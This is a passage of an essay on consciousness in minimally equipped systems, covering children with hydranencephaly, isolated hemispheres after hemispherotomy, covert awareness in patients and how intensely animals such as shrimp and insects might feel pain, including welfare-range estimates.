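Parents have strong motives to believe that their child knows and loves them, so Aleman and Merker checked the answers for signs of bias. Most parents would be glad to get a hug or a kiss, but 74% said that their child never gave any. Parents could also easily convince themselves that their child had once peered around an obstacle to look at something, but 87% said that this had never happened. The caregivers also reported that vision was worse than hearing, as doctors would expect from the pattern of damage.

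So the caregivers seem to observe behaviour carefully. But to answer "Does your child feel pain?" they also have to interpret it, and someone can describe a cry accurately and be wrong about its cause. The participants were also volunteers from a support group, and families whose children respond very little may be less likely to join one or to fill in a survey of more than 400 questions.

Professionals who examine the children may make the opposite mistake. Some of the children withdraw when strangers are present, and one caregiver wrote that a child acts as if asleep when a stranger touches her. In 1999, Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four children at home and judged all four to be conscious by the ordinary standards of neurology. Relatives' judgements are not always wishful. *Towards a New Assessment Tool for Caregivers of Patients* describes a study in which relatives of people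 with disorders of consciousness agreed with the doctors' diagnosis 76% of the time. But the doctors also relied on behaviour, so we can't tell from their agreement whether either group was right about experience.

These children probably do have feelings. Their behaviour is varied, depends on who is with them and fits the situation, and the main reason to doubt that they feel anything is the assumption that experience requires a cortex. But they are not simple in the way a worm is, because they still have a human brainstem and cerebellum, with billions of neurons, and some of them learn from experience.

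### A hemisphere cut off from everything

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy with a hemispherotomy, in which they disconnect all or much of one hemisphere to stop seizures from spreading. They cut its connections to the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply intact. The isolated cortex gets no information from the eyes, ears or skin and can't move any part of the body, although in some patients it still receives signals about smell.

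The person recovers with the other hemisphere, often very well. One woman in a recent study had an IQ of 102, slightly above average. She can report what her connected hemisphere experiences, but no one can get a report from the isolated one.

Split-brain surgery is different, because it cuts the connections between the hemispheres but leaves each connected to the body. Researchers can show a picture to one hemisphere of a split-brain patient and see how the hand that hemisphere controls responds.

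In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be experience in brain tissue that has no input from the world and no way of acting on it. Dreams make the idea easier to accept. A dreamer sees and hears things that aren't there and hardly moves, so vivid experience doesn't need much current input or output. Perhaps an isolated hemisphere could have something like an endless dream that nobody can ever report.

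Such an island would have no behaviour but might have plenty of cognition, like the dreamer who argued with acquaintances under ketamine. An isolated hemisphere might remember, imagine and reason with whatever abilities it had before the operation. If so, it would be a case of experience without behaviour, and we could learn little from it about a being that can't think.

### Looking for activity in isolated cortex

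In an early study, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) used brain scans that track blood flow and found that networks of brain areas were still active together in the isolated hemispheres of two children. A program trained to classify scans matched the pattern to that of minimally conscious patients, who show only slight or occasional signs of awareness.

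Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026, *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*) studied 26 people who had had the operation. They looked for the default-mode network, a group of areas that become more active when people daydream, remember or think about the future. They could analyse this network in only eight of the isolated hemispheres, because it was too damaged in the rest. In those eight, activity in the front and back of the network still rose and fell together, as in healthy people. But the usual tendency for other areas to become less active as the network becomes more active was weaker.

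Bauer and colleagues describe activity in this network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Such networks can survive in coma, under anaesthesia and in deep sleep, which suggests that their activity is not sufficient. But the evidence may not show that it is necessary, because psychedelics can disrupt these networks while people are having vivid experiences.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, used electrical recordings, which are a better guide to whether someone is awake or deeply asleep. They studied ten children aged two to eleven at the first recording. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large area towards the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The researchers recorded each child once in the year before the operation and again between seven months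 and three years after it. The children were awake, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons to keep them still. The researchers removed all signs of epileptic activity from the recordings and analysed at least three minutes of each.

They used two measures. One was the strength of slow waves, which repeat less than twice a second and are typical of deep sleep. The other was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of the signal falls as its frequency rises. Roughly,

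power at frequency *f* ∝ *f*^β,

where β is the exponent. If β is −1, doubling the frequency halves the power. If β is −3, doubling the frequency cuts the power to an eighth, so slow activity dominates much more. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, but not when people dream under ketamine.

After the operation, slow waves became stronger and the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The connected side did not change significantly. Colombo and colleagues compared the exponents with those of 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a recording. The connected side resembled the cortex of an awake child, while the isolated side resembled that of a child in deep sleep, even in recordings made years after the operation.

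The activity didn't exactly match normal deep sleep. The slow waves were weaker and longer, and there were no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus helps to produce. Activity on the diseased side had also been slightly slower than on the healthy side before surgery, so the operation didn't cause all of the difference between the two sides.

### Why the recordings don't rule out experience

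Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. They have good reason to connect slow waves with a lack of experience, because neurons repeatedly stop firing together during these waves, which interrupts the complex interactions that many theories require for consciousness.

But people sometimes have experiences during slow-wave activity. In three studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, researchers repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep. The sleepers described a dream after 12% to 45% of awakenings and reported no experience after 22% to 50%. The rest of the time, they thought they had been dreaming but couldn't say what about. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can also have strong slow waves while they are awake and conscious.

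These percentages probably overstate the chance that isolated cortex has experiences. Sleepers are less likely to report a dream when slow activity is strong and fast activity is weak, and the isolated cortex shows that combination all the time. But scalp electrodes may miss small areas that are more active. Recordings from inside the brain have shown such areas during sleepwalking and similar episodes, when the scalp recordings showed only sleep.

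Both research groups suggest testing the isolated cortex with magnetic pulses, as researchers do to calculate PCI. A complex response would be strong evidence for an island of awareness, but a simple one would leave some doubt.

Children with hydranencephaly, who have a brainstem but lack most of the cortex, seem to feel. A surgically isolated hemisphere, which is cortex without a brainstem, seems to be in something like dreamless sleep. Both cases fit Merker's view that the brainstem produces feeling. The isolated hemisphere also fits the view that the brainstem only keeps the cortex awake, but people who hold that view still have to explain why the children seem to feel.

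The operation seems to have reduced both experience and ability in the sleep-like hemisphere, so this case is not evidence that experience requires ability. Integrated information theory and functionalism both give reasons to expect little experience in cortex whose neurons repeatedly stop firing at the same time. An isolated hemisphere that stayed fully active would be a much better test.

### Brain tissue grown in a laboratory

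Bauer and colleagues mention brain organoids as another possible place to look for islands of awareness. According to *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, organoids have at most tens of millions of neurons, compared with 86 billion in an adult brain, and most scientists who work with organoids think they are not conscious. Lavazza (2021) reports in *‘Consciousnessoids’* that the electrical activity of organoids after ten months resembles that of some premature babies.

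The resemblance is hard to interpret because we don't know whether premature babies with such activity are conscious. An isolated hemisphere is also a stronger candidate for consciousness than an organoid because, as Colombo and colleagues point out, it developed in a brain that had a body and contact with the world. Someone who thinks consciousness requires such a history can rule out organoids but not the hemisphere. An organoid with experiences would be closer to a simple system than any patient is, but so far there is little reason to think one exists.

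### A face that G.K. can't report

The patient G.K. has lost much less. After an injury to the right side of his brain, he could see an object on his left if it appeared alone. If another object appeared on his right at the same time, he said he saw only the one on the right. When the object he did not report was a face, scans showed that an area of his brain that responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported seeing one.

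Block suggests that G.K. may experience the face in both situations, but may be unable to report it or use it in reasoning when something else competes with it. His suggestion relies on activity in the face area being similar in the two situations. If that activity is enough for an experience of a face, G.K. has one even when he cannot report it. But the patterns of activity are not identical, and even a small difference could matter. It is also possible that the activity produces experience only when other areas respond to it.

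Pautz thinks that when an experience is completely inaccessible, we can have at best weak, indirect reasons to believe it exists. G.K.'s denial isn't decisive evidence against Block's suggestion, since someone without access to an experience would deny having it. For the same reason, G.K. could never confirm the suggestion, however carefully anyone questioned him.

Even if Block is right, G.K. is a poor model for a simple creature, as are the people in Sperling's experiment, because he can recognise faces and loses access to one only when something else is also in view.

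### Patients who can think but can't respond

Some patients with severe brain injuries seem unaware of their surroundings but can follow instructions to imagine things. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, areas involved in planning movement became active. When they asked her to imagine walking around her home, other areas became active. Healthy volunteers showed similar activity in both tasks.

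Three of the patients in *Caregiver reactions to neuroimaging evidence of covert consciousness* showed definite signs of hidden consciousness. Three others showed only basic attention, which was not enough to tell whether they were conscious. After learning about the scans, one father began talking to his son as an adult rather than as the teenager he had been when injured.

Doctors call this condition cognitive–motor dissociation. Huang (2023), in *Temporospatial Nestedness in Consciousness*, explains that researchers can describe it by treating responsiveness as separate from both wakefulness and awareness. To imagine tennis on request, a patient has to understand the request, remember it and keep the image in mind. She can no longer respond through behaviour but has kept much of her cognition, so she is not an example of rich experience with few cognitive abilities. The table compares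 her with the other cases.

| Case | Ability to act | Ability to think | Main reason to suspect experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child with hydranencephaly | Limited | Very limited | Emotional behaviour |
| Isolated hemisphere | None | Unknown | It was once part of a conscious brain |
| G.K. and the unreported face | Normal, but not in response to the face | Normal, but not about the face | Activity in the face area |
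| Unresponsive patient who follows commands | None that others can see | Considerable | Deliberate imagery in the scanner |

Only the first row describes someone who seems to have feelings despite very limited abilities. The last row contains the strongest evidence of experience, but it is strong because the patient can still think.

### How common, and how strong

One child who felt pain without a working cortex would be enough to show that pain doesn't require one, even if most children with the same injury felt nothing. We can't estimate from these studies how common such cases are, because none used a random sample. The survey relied on volunteers, Colombo and colleagues chose children whose operations had controlled their seizures, and Bauer and colleagues could analyse only the least damaged networks.

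The cases are even weaker evidence about intensity. Merker says that the children's crying has many gradations, from fussing upwards, so caregivers may be able to tell when a child is more distressed than at other times. That would be evidence about how many levels of distress the child can feel (her resolution), but not about how severe the worst of them is compared with another person's pain. Loudness isn't a reliable guide to severity, because the cats with sham rage reacted more violently without a cortex than with one, and a quiet child may find it hard to make a sound.

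Parents sometimes have to ask for pain relief when their child cries during a medical procedure, and Merker reports that the request can surprise the staff. The evidence from these children shows a reasonable chance that the procedure hurts, which is enough for a doctor to decide what to do, even without knowing how the child's pain compares with anyone else's.

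## Animals with small nervous systems: how intense their pain could be

We can't tell from the crying of a child without a cortex how severe her worst pain is, and we have the same problem with animals. A shrimp has roughly 100,000 neurons, about a millionth as many as a person. If shrimp feel pain at all, being boiled might hurt them as much as a stubbed toe hurts us, as much as being boiled would hurt us, or more.

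### Range and resolution

Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim, whose Welfare Footprint project estimates how much animals suffer in food production, distinguish an animal's resolution from its intensity range. Resolution is how many levels of pain the animal can tell apart, and intensity range is the span between the weakest and strongest feelings it can have. Similarly, a thermometer may go up to 50 degrees or to 500, and either may have many marks or few.

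If a creature has *n* levels of pain, its pain level can carry at most log₂ *n* bits of information about how serious a threat is. That is 1 bit for two levels and 4 bits for sixteen. The table combines each of these numbers of levels with two ranges of intensity, using an invented scale on which the pain of a person's severe burn scores 10.

| | Two levels (1 bit) | Sixteen levels (4 bits) |
|---|---|---|
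| Narrow range | 0 or 1 | 0, 0.07, 0.13 and so on up to 1 |
| Wide range | 0 or 10 | 0, 0.67, 1.33 and so on up to 10 |

The number of bits an animal uses to represent pain limits how many levels of pain it can have, but doesn't determine how bad the worst level feels. An animal with four bits might feel either no pain or one of fifteen levels of mild discomfort. If a worm wriggles harder as a surface gets hotter, that is some evidence about how many levels of pain it can have, but not about how intense the worst level is.

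Humans have a wide range of pain intensity and high resolution, meaning many levels within that range. This is the only combination of range and resolution that Alonso and Schuck-Paim are confident exists, but they consider all four as possible starting points for the first animals that felt anything. A narrow range with few levels would suit an animal with little energy to spare and few decisions to make. A narrow range with many levels could evolve if small local circuits can add levels using few extra resources, and stronger pain might evolve later. A wide range with few levels requires some way of amplifying a signal, such as faster neural firing or the release of chemicals throughout the nervous system. A wide range with many levels could have existed from the start if feeling anything requires a complicated brain, because such a brain might also be able to produce agony.

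Alonso and Schuck-Paim expect animals with more complex brains to have a higher resolution, because a system with more parts can be in more distinct states. They don't think it follows that animals with simpler brains have a narrower range.

### Compression and expansion

Animals that evolve finer-grained feelings may or may not also come to feel worse pain. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver reports that the philosopher Henry Shevlin described both possibilities in an unpublished draft. On the compression account, the best and worst feelings stay as intense as they were, and the new levels fit between them. On the expansion account, the new levels extend the range at both ends, so the worst pain becomes more intense.

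Suppose an ancestor has two levels of pain, 0 and 10, and its descendants evolve sixteen levels. Under compression, the steps between levels shrink to about 0.67 and the worst pain is still 10. Under expansion, if the steps stay the same size, the worst pain rises to 150. If we are the descendants, our ancestor's worst pain was as bad as ours under compression, but only a fifteenth as bad under this expansion.

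Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer the expansion account. There may even be some reason to prefer compression, because it could be an easier way to add levels. Human senses often roughly follow Weber's law, which says that the smallest difference we can notice is a fixed proportion of the stimulus. Suppose an animal has sixteen levels of pain and can tell two pains apart only if one is 10% stronger than the other. If sixteen more levels were added at the top of its range, its worst pain would have to become 1.1¹⁶, or about 4.6, times as strong. Fitting them within the existing range would only require the animal to notice differences of about 5%.

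Nobody knows whether a worm's pain follows Weber's law. Compression implies that the first animals to feel pain had about as wide a range of intensity as their descendants, but we don't know how wide that range is in most living animals. So it doesn't imply that those first animals could be in agony.

### Does a simple animal need strong pain?

Jason Schukraft surveyed the evidence on intensity range in *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Valenced experiences are those that feel good or bad. Schukraft first considered what pleasure and pain evolved to do, then how other mental abilities might affect their intensity, and finally looked for signs of intensity that researchers could measure.

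Pain plausibly evolved because it makes animals avoid harm, helps them weigh one need against another, and teaches them what to avoid in future. Schukraft uses this to criticise the animal advocate Matt Ball, who wrote that an insect's most intense sensation would be "the palest hint of a feeling". Schukraft argues that such a faint feeling would do a poor job of making an insect flee.

Ball could reply that an insect's pain can be faint and still outweigh its hunger, if the hunger is even fainter. Schukraft doubts that this reply is coherent. Strong feelings and strong urges normally go together, so anyone who claims that insects have one without the other has to explain how that evolved. But we know about this connection mainly from people, and an animal's choices show only how strong its feelings are relative to each other. Schukraft's argument is therefore good evidence that an insect's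 pains aren't all equally negligible to the insect, but weaker evidence that they would seem strong to us.

Richard Dawkins has suggested that simple animals might need more pain than we do. A person who burns her hand on a stove can work out what happened, so mild pain is enough to teach her. An animal that learns slowly may need stronger pain to learn the same thing. Schukraft considers a similar argument but calls it entirely speculative, because learning may depend more on how regularly a warning precedes the harm than on how much the harm hurts. Dawkins's suggestion also applies only to animals that learn, so it gives no reason to expect strong pain in an animal that pulls away from heat but learns nothing from being burned.

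Some animals also benefit little from learning. Many insects live only a few weeks and produce large numbers of offspring, most of which die young. Some researchers have speculated that short-lived animals are less sensitive to pain, because they gain more from reproducing early than from learning to avoid slow damage. They would still benefit from a warning that they were about to die.

### Why a weaker pain might do

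An animal in extreme pain stops feeding and mating, and prolonged stress can slow its growth and weaken its immune system. According to a framework called the "Sentience Bargain", extreme pain evolves only when its benefits outweigh these harms. The main benefit is that it overrides every other motive when the animal's life is at stake. This helps only if the animal can act on it, so a barnacle that can't leave its rock would gain little from an overwhelming urge to escape.

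A weak signal can also cause a strong response, so violent behaviour is not a reliable sign of intense pain. A faint pain might be enough to make a fish thrash or a fly take off if the animal's nervous system responds to it strongly, just as a light touch on a trigger can fire a gun because the energy comes from the cartridge.

The example of the trigger also weakens the argument that natural selection would favor faint pain because intense pain has greater disadvantages. The known disadvantages of agony, such as stress and missed meals, come from the body's response. If a faint feeling can cause the whole response, an intense feeling with the same response might be no worse for the animal, and natural selection would then not favor the faint one. To show that intense pain is a disadvantage in itself, researchers would have to show that producing the feeling takes more energy or more neurons,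 and they don't yet know what produces it.

Pain can be more useful or more dangerous to an animal depending on which other animals are around. Barbara Finlay and Supriya Syal argue that humans came to find more things painful than other primates do because an obvious display of distress brings help. A solitary insect has nobody to help it. Prey animals benefit from hiding their injuries because predators prefer to attack wounded animals. Evolution could have made prey better at concealing pain or made them feel less of it, and an observer would see the same calm behavior in either case.

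### A creature with only two states

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, has discussed the extreme case of a creature that is always either in no pain or in the worst pain possible. If a creature can feel only one level of pain, that pain is the worst it can feel, but it isn't necessarily the worst that any creature can feel.

Alonso and Schuck-Paim reject the second claim because it would mean that the earliest feeling animals suffered almost without limit and that pain became milder as brains became more complex. They think energy and physiology must limit how intense a simple animal's pain can be. This is plausible if a stronger feeling requires a stronger signal, but the argument from costs relies on the same assumption.

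A further reason for doubt is that severe pain can leave a person unable to do anything else. If every scrape had this effect on an animal, it would have no time to feed. Schukraft concludes that evolution is unlikely to produce animals whose feelings are always extremely strong. An animal with a single level of pain could avoid this problem if the pain were mild enough to have several times a day, or if it were agony that only mortal danger caused. The two-state creature is therefore most believable if it is hardly ever in pain.

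### Abilities that make pain better or worse

An injection may be worse for a dog than for a person, because the dog doesn't know that it will soon be over or that it is good for him. The philosopher Sahar Akhtar argues from such cases that pain may sometimes be worse for animals than for people. Animals may be unable to remember times without pain, look forward to relief or turn their attention to something else.

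But the same abilities can also make pain worse. Schukraft goes through them one at a time, and the table summarises the effects he considers.

| Ability | How it might reduce suffering | How it might increase suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the past and imagining the future | Expecting relief | Dreading more pain |
| Understanding reasons | Knowing that the pain serves a purpose | Resenting pain that seems unfair |
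| Controlling attention | Concentrating on something else | No clear effect |
| Learning quickly | Needing only a mild warning | No clear effect |
| Self-awareness | Understanding that one's own pain will end | Fearing one's own death |
| Having complex emotions | Taking comfort in company | Depression, loneliness and shame |

He concludes that "cognitive sophistication" covers several loosely related traits that affect intensity in different directions, so it is a poor guide to how intensely an animal feels. Most of the table is based on plausible reasoning rather than experiments. There is modest evidence about attention, since people who are better at ignoring irrelevant information tend to be less sensitive to pain in the laboratory. But this evidence only compares humans with one another, and the effect may not extend to differences between species.

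Akhtar suggests that animals with only a rudimentary sense of time may be worst off, because they can dread pain but can't comfort themselves with the thought that it will end. Schukraft thinks this may be true of many birds and mammals. A worm presumably can't dread pain or comfort itself in this way, so Akhtar's argument gives us little reason to think a worm suffers more than a dog.

Complex emotions are the only item in the table that Schukraft expects to widen an animal's range overall. They add new kinds of suffering, some of which may be worse than physical pain. In a 2011 study, people with severe depression had lost about 80% of their wellbeing, nearly twice the loss associated with extreme pain or discomfort. So an animal without such emotions might have a narrower range than a person even if a burn hurts it just as much. This is compatible with the claim that a simple animal's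 physical pain can be as severe as ours.

It isn't obvious which animals lack such emotions. When researchers shook fruit flies for several days in a way the flies couldn't control, the flies became less active and consumed much less of a sweet reward, though their reflexes were unchanged. Loss of interest in rewards is part of human depression. The flies may have felt something like depression, or they may just have stopped responding to sugar.

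Several of these traits affect what an animal usually feels (what Schukraft calls its characteristic range) more than the worst it could feel (its possible range). In his example, pigs and chickens could both feel as bad as −100, but pigs commonly feel as bad as −90 and chickens only −10. Someone deciding which animals to help would need to know both ranges.

### The search for a measure

Schukraft found no good objective measure of pain intensity that works across species, so researchers have to guess it from an animal's abilities. Behaviour is hard to compare because the same behaviour can mean different things in different species. In an unfamiliar place, a mouse urinates to mark its scent, while a rat does so because it is afraid. Researchers have scales for grading the facial expressions of mice, rabbits and horses, but they can't tell whether a given score means the same amount of pain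 in each. Combinations of heart rate, pupil size, sweating and similar signs aren't yet reliable enough for doctors to use even with human patients.

The most promising sign he found is gamma activity, a rhythm in the brain's electrical signals of 30 to 150 cycles a second. Its strength matches people's reports of how much something hurts, and is also associated with signs of pain in rats and mice. This makes it useful for ranking one mouse's pains. To compare a mouse's pain with a person's, we'd also need to know that gamma activity of a given strength feels equally bad in both. That would be harder to establish for an insect, whose brain is much less like ours than a mouse's is.

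Schukraft is more confident about mammals because their emotional circuits and behaviour resemble ours. He thinks their intensity range is more likely to be roughly similar to ours than much narrower. This conclusion relies on similarities between mammals, so we can infer little from it about shrimp or flies.

### What neuron counts can show

Some writers have proposed using the number of neurons, which we can at least count, as a rough guide to how much an animal's welfare matters. A person has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so by this measure a given improvement in welfare counts about 390 times as much for the person. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, so its pains would presumably matter three times as much as ours.

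Shriver accepts that neuron counts are somewhat informative, because every ability that matters for welfare requires some minimum number of neurons, and an animal with more neurons can usually process more information. But processing power also depends on how many connections the neurons have, how fast they fire and how closely they are packed. And more processing power might let an animal make finer distinctions without making its worst pain any worse.

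Brain scans don't show that more neurons mean more pain. Within one person, activity in certain areas usually rises as pain gets worse. But two people who rate their pain 8 out of 10 can have very different amounts of activity. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues trained a program to recognise from a scan whether someone was in physical pain. It was right more than 90% of the time, but it had to use areas where activity fell as well as those where it rose. Studies of chronic pain most often find that areas linked to pain have shrunk. These findings complicate Pautz's suggestion that firing rates determine intensity, since the pattern of activity seems to matter as well as the amount.

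Shriver also imagines a network of eight neurons in which one connection is replaced with a chain of five more neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 62.5% more neurons but responds to every input as before, so it would be odd if its feelings could now be 62.5% stronger. This is persuasive if what a network does determines what it feels, but someone who thinks experience depends on physical structure could disagree. Even if the thought experiment works, real brains tend to eliminate redundant neurons, so the extra neurons in a large brain are probably doing something.

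Tomasik has suggested that the intensity of pain depends on the proportion of neurons that are active, not the total number. If 1,000 neurons respond to pain, they make up 10% of a brain with 10,000 neurons and 0.01% of a brain with 10 million. On this view, pain could make up a tiny creature's whole experience. Schukraft found little evidence for this view. A version of Shriver's objection also applies, because the view implies that adding neurons unrelated to pain would make a creature's pain milder.

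Even if neuron counts affect how intense pain can be, we'd need to know how much. The table gives a shrimp's intensity range as a fraction of a person's under different assumptions about this effect, taking the shrimp to have 100,000 neurons and the person 86 billion.

| Intensity range grows in proportion to | Shrimp's range compared with a person's |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as all feeling animals have the same range | The same |
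| The logarithm of the number of neurons | A little under half |
| The number of neurons | 1/860,000 |
| The square of the number of neurons | About 1/740 billion |

We can't tell which row is right by studying people, because their neuron counts are too similar. Estimates for the human brain run from 61 to 99 billion neurons. Even if range grew with the square of the neuron count, a person with 99 billion would have a range only about 2.6 times as wide as a person with 61 billion. That difference could easily go unnoticed among the other reasons people differ in how much things hurt.

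### Do insects feel anything?

An insect's pain can't be intense if insects have no feelings. Like Merker, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein (2016) think the vertebrate midbrain is enough for a basic form of experience, because it combines the information an animal needs to decide what to do. Insects have no brainstem, but Barron and Klein proposed that structures such as the central complex and the mushroom bodies play a similar role.

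Their argument depends on whether the midbrain is enough for experience in vertebrates. Merker's observations of children described as lacking a cortex give this some support, but those children often have some cortex left. The Sentience Bargain draws a more cautious conclusion from the same anatomy, that feeling may require less brain than people often assume, and doesn't claim that insects feel.

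Some behavioural evidence comes from animals that trade off avoiding harm against getting something they want. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel (2009) gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more reluctant to leave a preferred kind of shell, so their response was more than a simple reflex. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022) let bumblebees drink sugar water from heated or unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heated feeders when both kinds were equally sweet, but used the heated ones more as the unheated ones became less sweet. They relied on colours they had learned to associate with each feeder, so the decision involved the brain and not only nerves in the feet or mouth.

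These experiments suggest that insects and crustaceans weigh harm against benefit, which is plausibly one of the things pain evolved to do. A machine could do this without feeling anything, by subtracting one number from another. If the bees do feel the heat, we can infer that it bothers them less than losing a certain amount of sugar would, but we still don't know how much either bothers them.

We can infer even less about intensity from Barron and Klein's comparison. It concerns whether the insect brain does the right kind of processing for experience, and that processing could accompany faint or strong feelings.

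Distraction may be a better sign of severity. Trout normally avoid unfamiliar objects. Lynne Sneddon and colleagues (2003) found that trout injected with acid paid less attention to such an object, but avoided it again after a dose of morphine. Apparently the pain was strong enough to distract them from their fear. A similar result in insects would be evidence that some of their pains are severe compared with their other feelings, though those other feelings might all be mild.

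Some observations suggest that insects don't feel much when they are injured. Craig Eisemann and colleagues reported in 1984 that insects keep putting weight on a crushed leg, and that a locust may keep eating while a mantis eats it. A mammal in severe pain would be very unlikely to behave this way. But an animal can be insensitive to one kind of damage and sensitive to another. People, for example, feel no pain from carbon monoxide, which can kill them. The locust's behavior is therefore good evidence about how being eaten feels to it, but much weaker evidence about how a hot surface feels to an insect.

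### Estimates of welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, by a team led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, gives numerical estimates of how intense pleasure and pain could be in 11 farmed species relative to humans. To draw conclusions about welfare from these intensities, the team assumes that only pleasure and pain matter for welfare, and that an animal's pleasures can be as intense as its pains.

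The next table shows some of the estimates in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, as percentages of the human range. Some of the low estimates are zero because they include the chance that an animal feels nothing.

| Animal | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Middle estimate (median) | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.5% | 51% | 103% |
| Chicken | 0.2% | 33% | 86% |
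| Bee | 0% | 7% | 45% |
| Shrimp | 0% | 3% | 110% |
| Black soldier fly | 0% | 1.4% | 22% |
| Silkworm | 0% | 0.1% | 7% |

The shrimp's range could therefore be anything from nothing to slightly more than a person's. The middle estimate is also unstable. In the 2024 book *Weighing Animal Welfare*, Fischer's team puts the median for shrimp at about 5% and the average at 8%. The team describes its results as tentative and says there is no accepted method for comparing welfare between species.

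Much of the difference between species in Rethink Priorities' estimates comes from counting traits. The team listed abilities and behaviours that might go with stronger pleasures and pains, such as learning from harm or showing signs of anxiety, and recorded which species had them. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that researchers know less about most invertebrates than about land vertebrates, and that many of the least-studied traits are emotional ones. Evidence that an animal lacks a trait is also rare. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* points out that the low figures for insects partly reflect limited evidence. A silkworm may score below a bee because it feels less, or because scientists have studied bees far more.

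More basically, it is circular to use these figures to decide whether a simple animal could feel intensely, because counting traits assumes that animals with more abilities tend to feel more strongly. If intensity of feeling can vary independently of ability, a count of abilities could miss intense feeling in a simple animal. Schukraft's survey, an earlier part of the same research programme, found that many mental abilities might make pain either better or worse.

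### How the assumed range changes a decision

The book's 8% for shrimp is a weighted average of three models. The equality model assumes that every animal with feelings has the same range as a person, so its figure of 40% equals the chance that shrimp feel anything. The simple additive model counts traits, and the neurophysiological model uses features of the nervous system.

Suppose a charity can spare either one person an hour of severe pain or 1,000 shrimp an hour of pain equally near the top of their own range. If the person's pain counts as 1 unit and pains can be added together, the shrimp's total is 1,000 times the ratio of a shrimp's pain range to a person's.

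| Model | Weight in the average | Shrimp's range, allowing for the chance that they feel nothing | Total for 1,000 shrimp | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 10% | 40% | 400 | Shrimp |
| Simple additive | 60% | 6.6% | 66 | Shrimp |
| Neurophysiological | 30% | 0.035% | 0.35 | Person |
| Weighted average | 100% | 8% | 80 | Shrimp |

The average is 0.1 × 40% + 0.6 × 6.6% + 0.3 × 0.035%, or about 8%. Half of it comes from the equality model, although that model has only a tenth of the weight. The weights are the team's judgement of how plausible each model is, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

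The figures also combine uncertainty about whether shrimp feel anything with uncertainty about how intense their experience is if they do. If the chance that shrimp feel anything is 40%, dividing by 0.4 gives the range for shrimp that do feel, which is 100%, 16.5% or about 0.09% of a person's, depending on the model. Better evidence that shrimp feel pain would raise that 40%, but it could multiply each total in the table by at most two and a half, while the choice of model changes the total by a factor of more than a thousand. Even if the charity were certain that shrimp feel pain, the person's total under the neurophysiological model would still be larger, at 1 compared with about 0.9 for the shrimp.

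## Why the claim is hard to test

Estimates of how strongly a shrimp can feel differ more than a thousandfold depending on the model, and it isn't obvious what observations of a shrimp would show which model is right. This is partly because simple systems do so little, but some of the difficulty would remain no matter how much they did.

### What a simple creature can show us

Nobody can observe another being's experience directly. Kleiner and Hoel (2020) explain in *Falsification and consciousness* that researchers therefore infer it from reports such as "I saw a face" or, when a being can't talk, from its behaviour. Reporting and behaving are both abilities, so a creature with few abilities can give us little evidence about its experience.

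Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that burns hurt the heat-avoiding animal severely, and we then see it pull away from a hot wire. If it would pull away just as reliably with faint pain or none, the chance is still 20%. Its failure to avoid the wire afterwards doesn't lower the chance either, because it can't learn to do so. Now suppose we start with the same 20% for a dog, which pulls away, limps and avoids the wire for a week. If dogs behave like this 90% of the time when a burn hurts severely and 30% of the time when it doesn't, the chance rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%.

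One reply is that researchers already study beings that can't talk. As Birch and colleagues point out, anyone who thinks a lack of speech rules out studying animal consciousness should say the same about babies and minimally conscious patients. Some animals can also learn to report without words. Researchers damaged the visual cortex of monkeys they had trained to signal whether a stimulus was there. When a stimulus appeared in the affected part of their visual field, the monkeys signalled that nothing was there, but they could still use information about it when forced to choose, as people with blindsight can.

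Researchers can also work without a report on each trial. They first find an automatic response, such as a certain eye movement, that corresponds to what people say they see, and then rely on that response alone. But these methods require a creature that can learn to signal, or one similar enough to people that the same response probably means the same thing, and the heat-avoiding animal is neither.

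### Measures that assume the link

Researchers can score an animal on many tests instead of relying on one behaviour, but most of the tests measure abilities, including most of those in Birch and colleagues' five-dimensional profile. The two-tier account of the philosophers Leonard Dung and Albert Newen also uses cognitive abilities to place animals on its dimensions of consciousness.

If a researcher scores the richness of animals' vision by counting how many colours they can tell apart, she can't then use those scores to test whether animals with better colour discrimination have richer vision, because she assumed that they do when she chose the measure.

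A defender of these tests could say that the link between ability and experience isn't arbitrary, because we can check it in people. People who say red and green look alike usually can't tell them apart. This is a good reason to use such tests on animals fairly similar to us, and to count a high score as evidence of rich experience. A low score is harder to interpret, because an animal with rich experience but few abilities would also score low.

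The indicator method of Patrick Butlin and colleagues has a similar limitation. They listed features that various theories associate with consciousness, so that researchers can check how many an AI system has. They assume computational functionalism, and *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* notes that they include recurrent processing theory only by treating feedback as part of an algorithm, not as a physical loop. The six-unit lattice performs hardly any of the listed functions, so it would score close to zero whatever its Φ. That score may be right, but it can't show that integrated information theory is wrong about the lattice, because the method assumes from the start that the theory is wrong.

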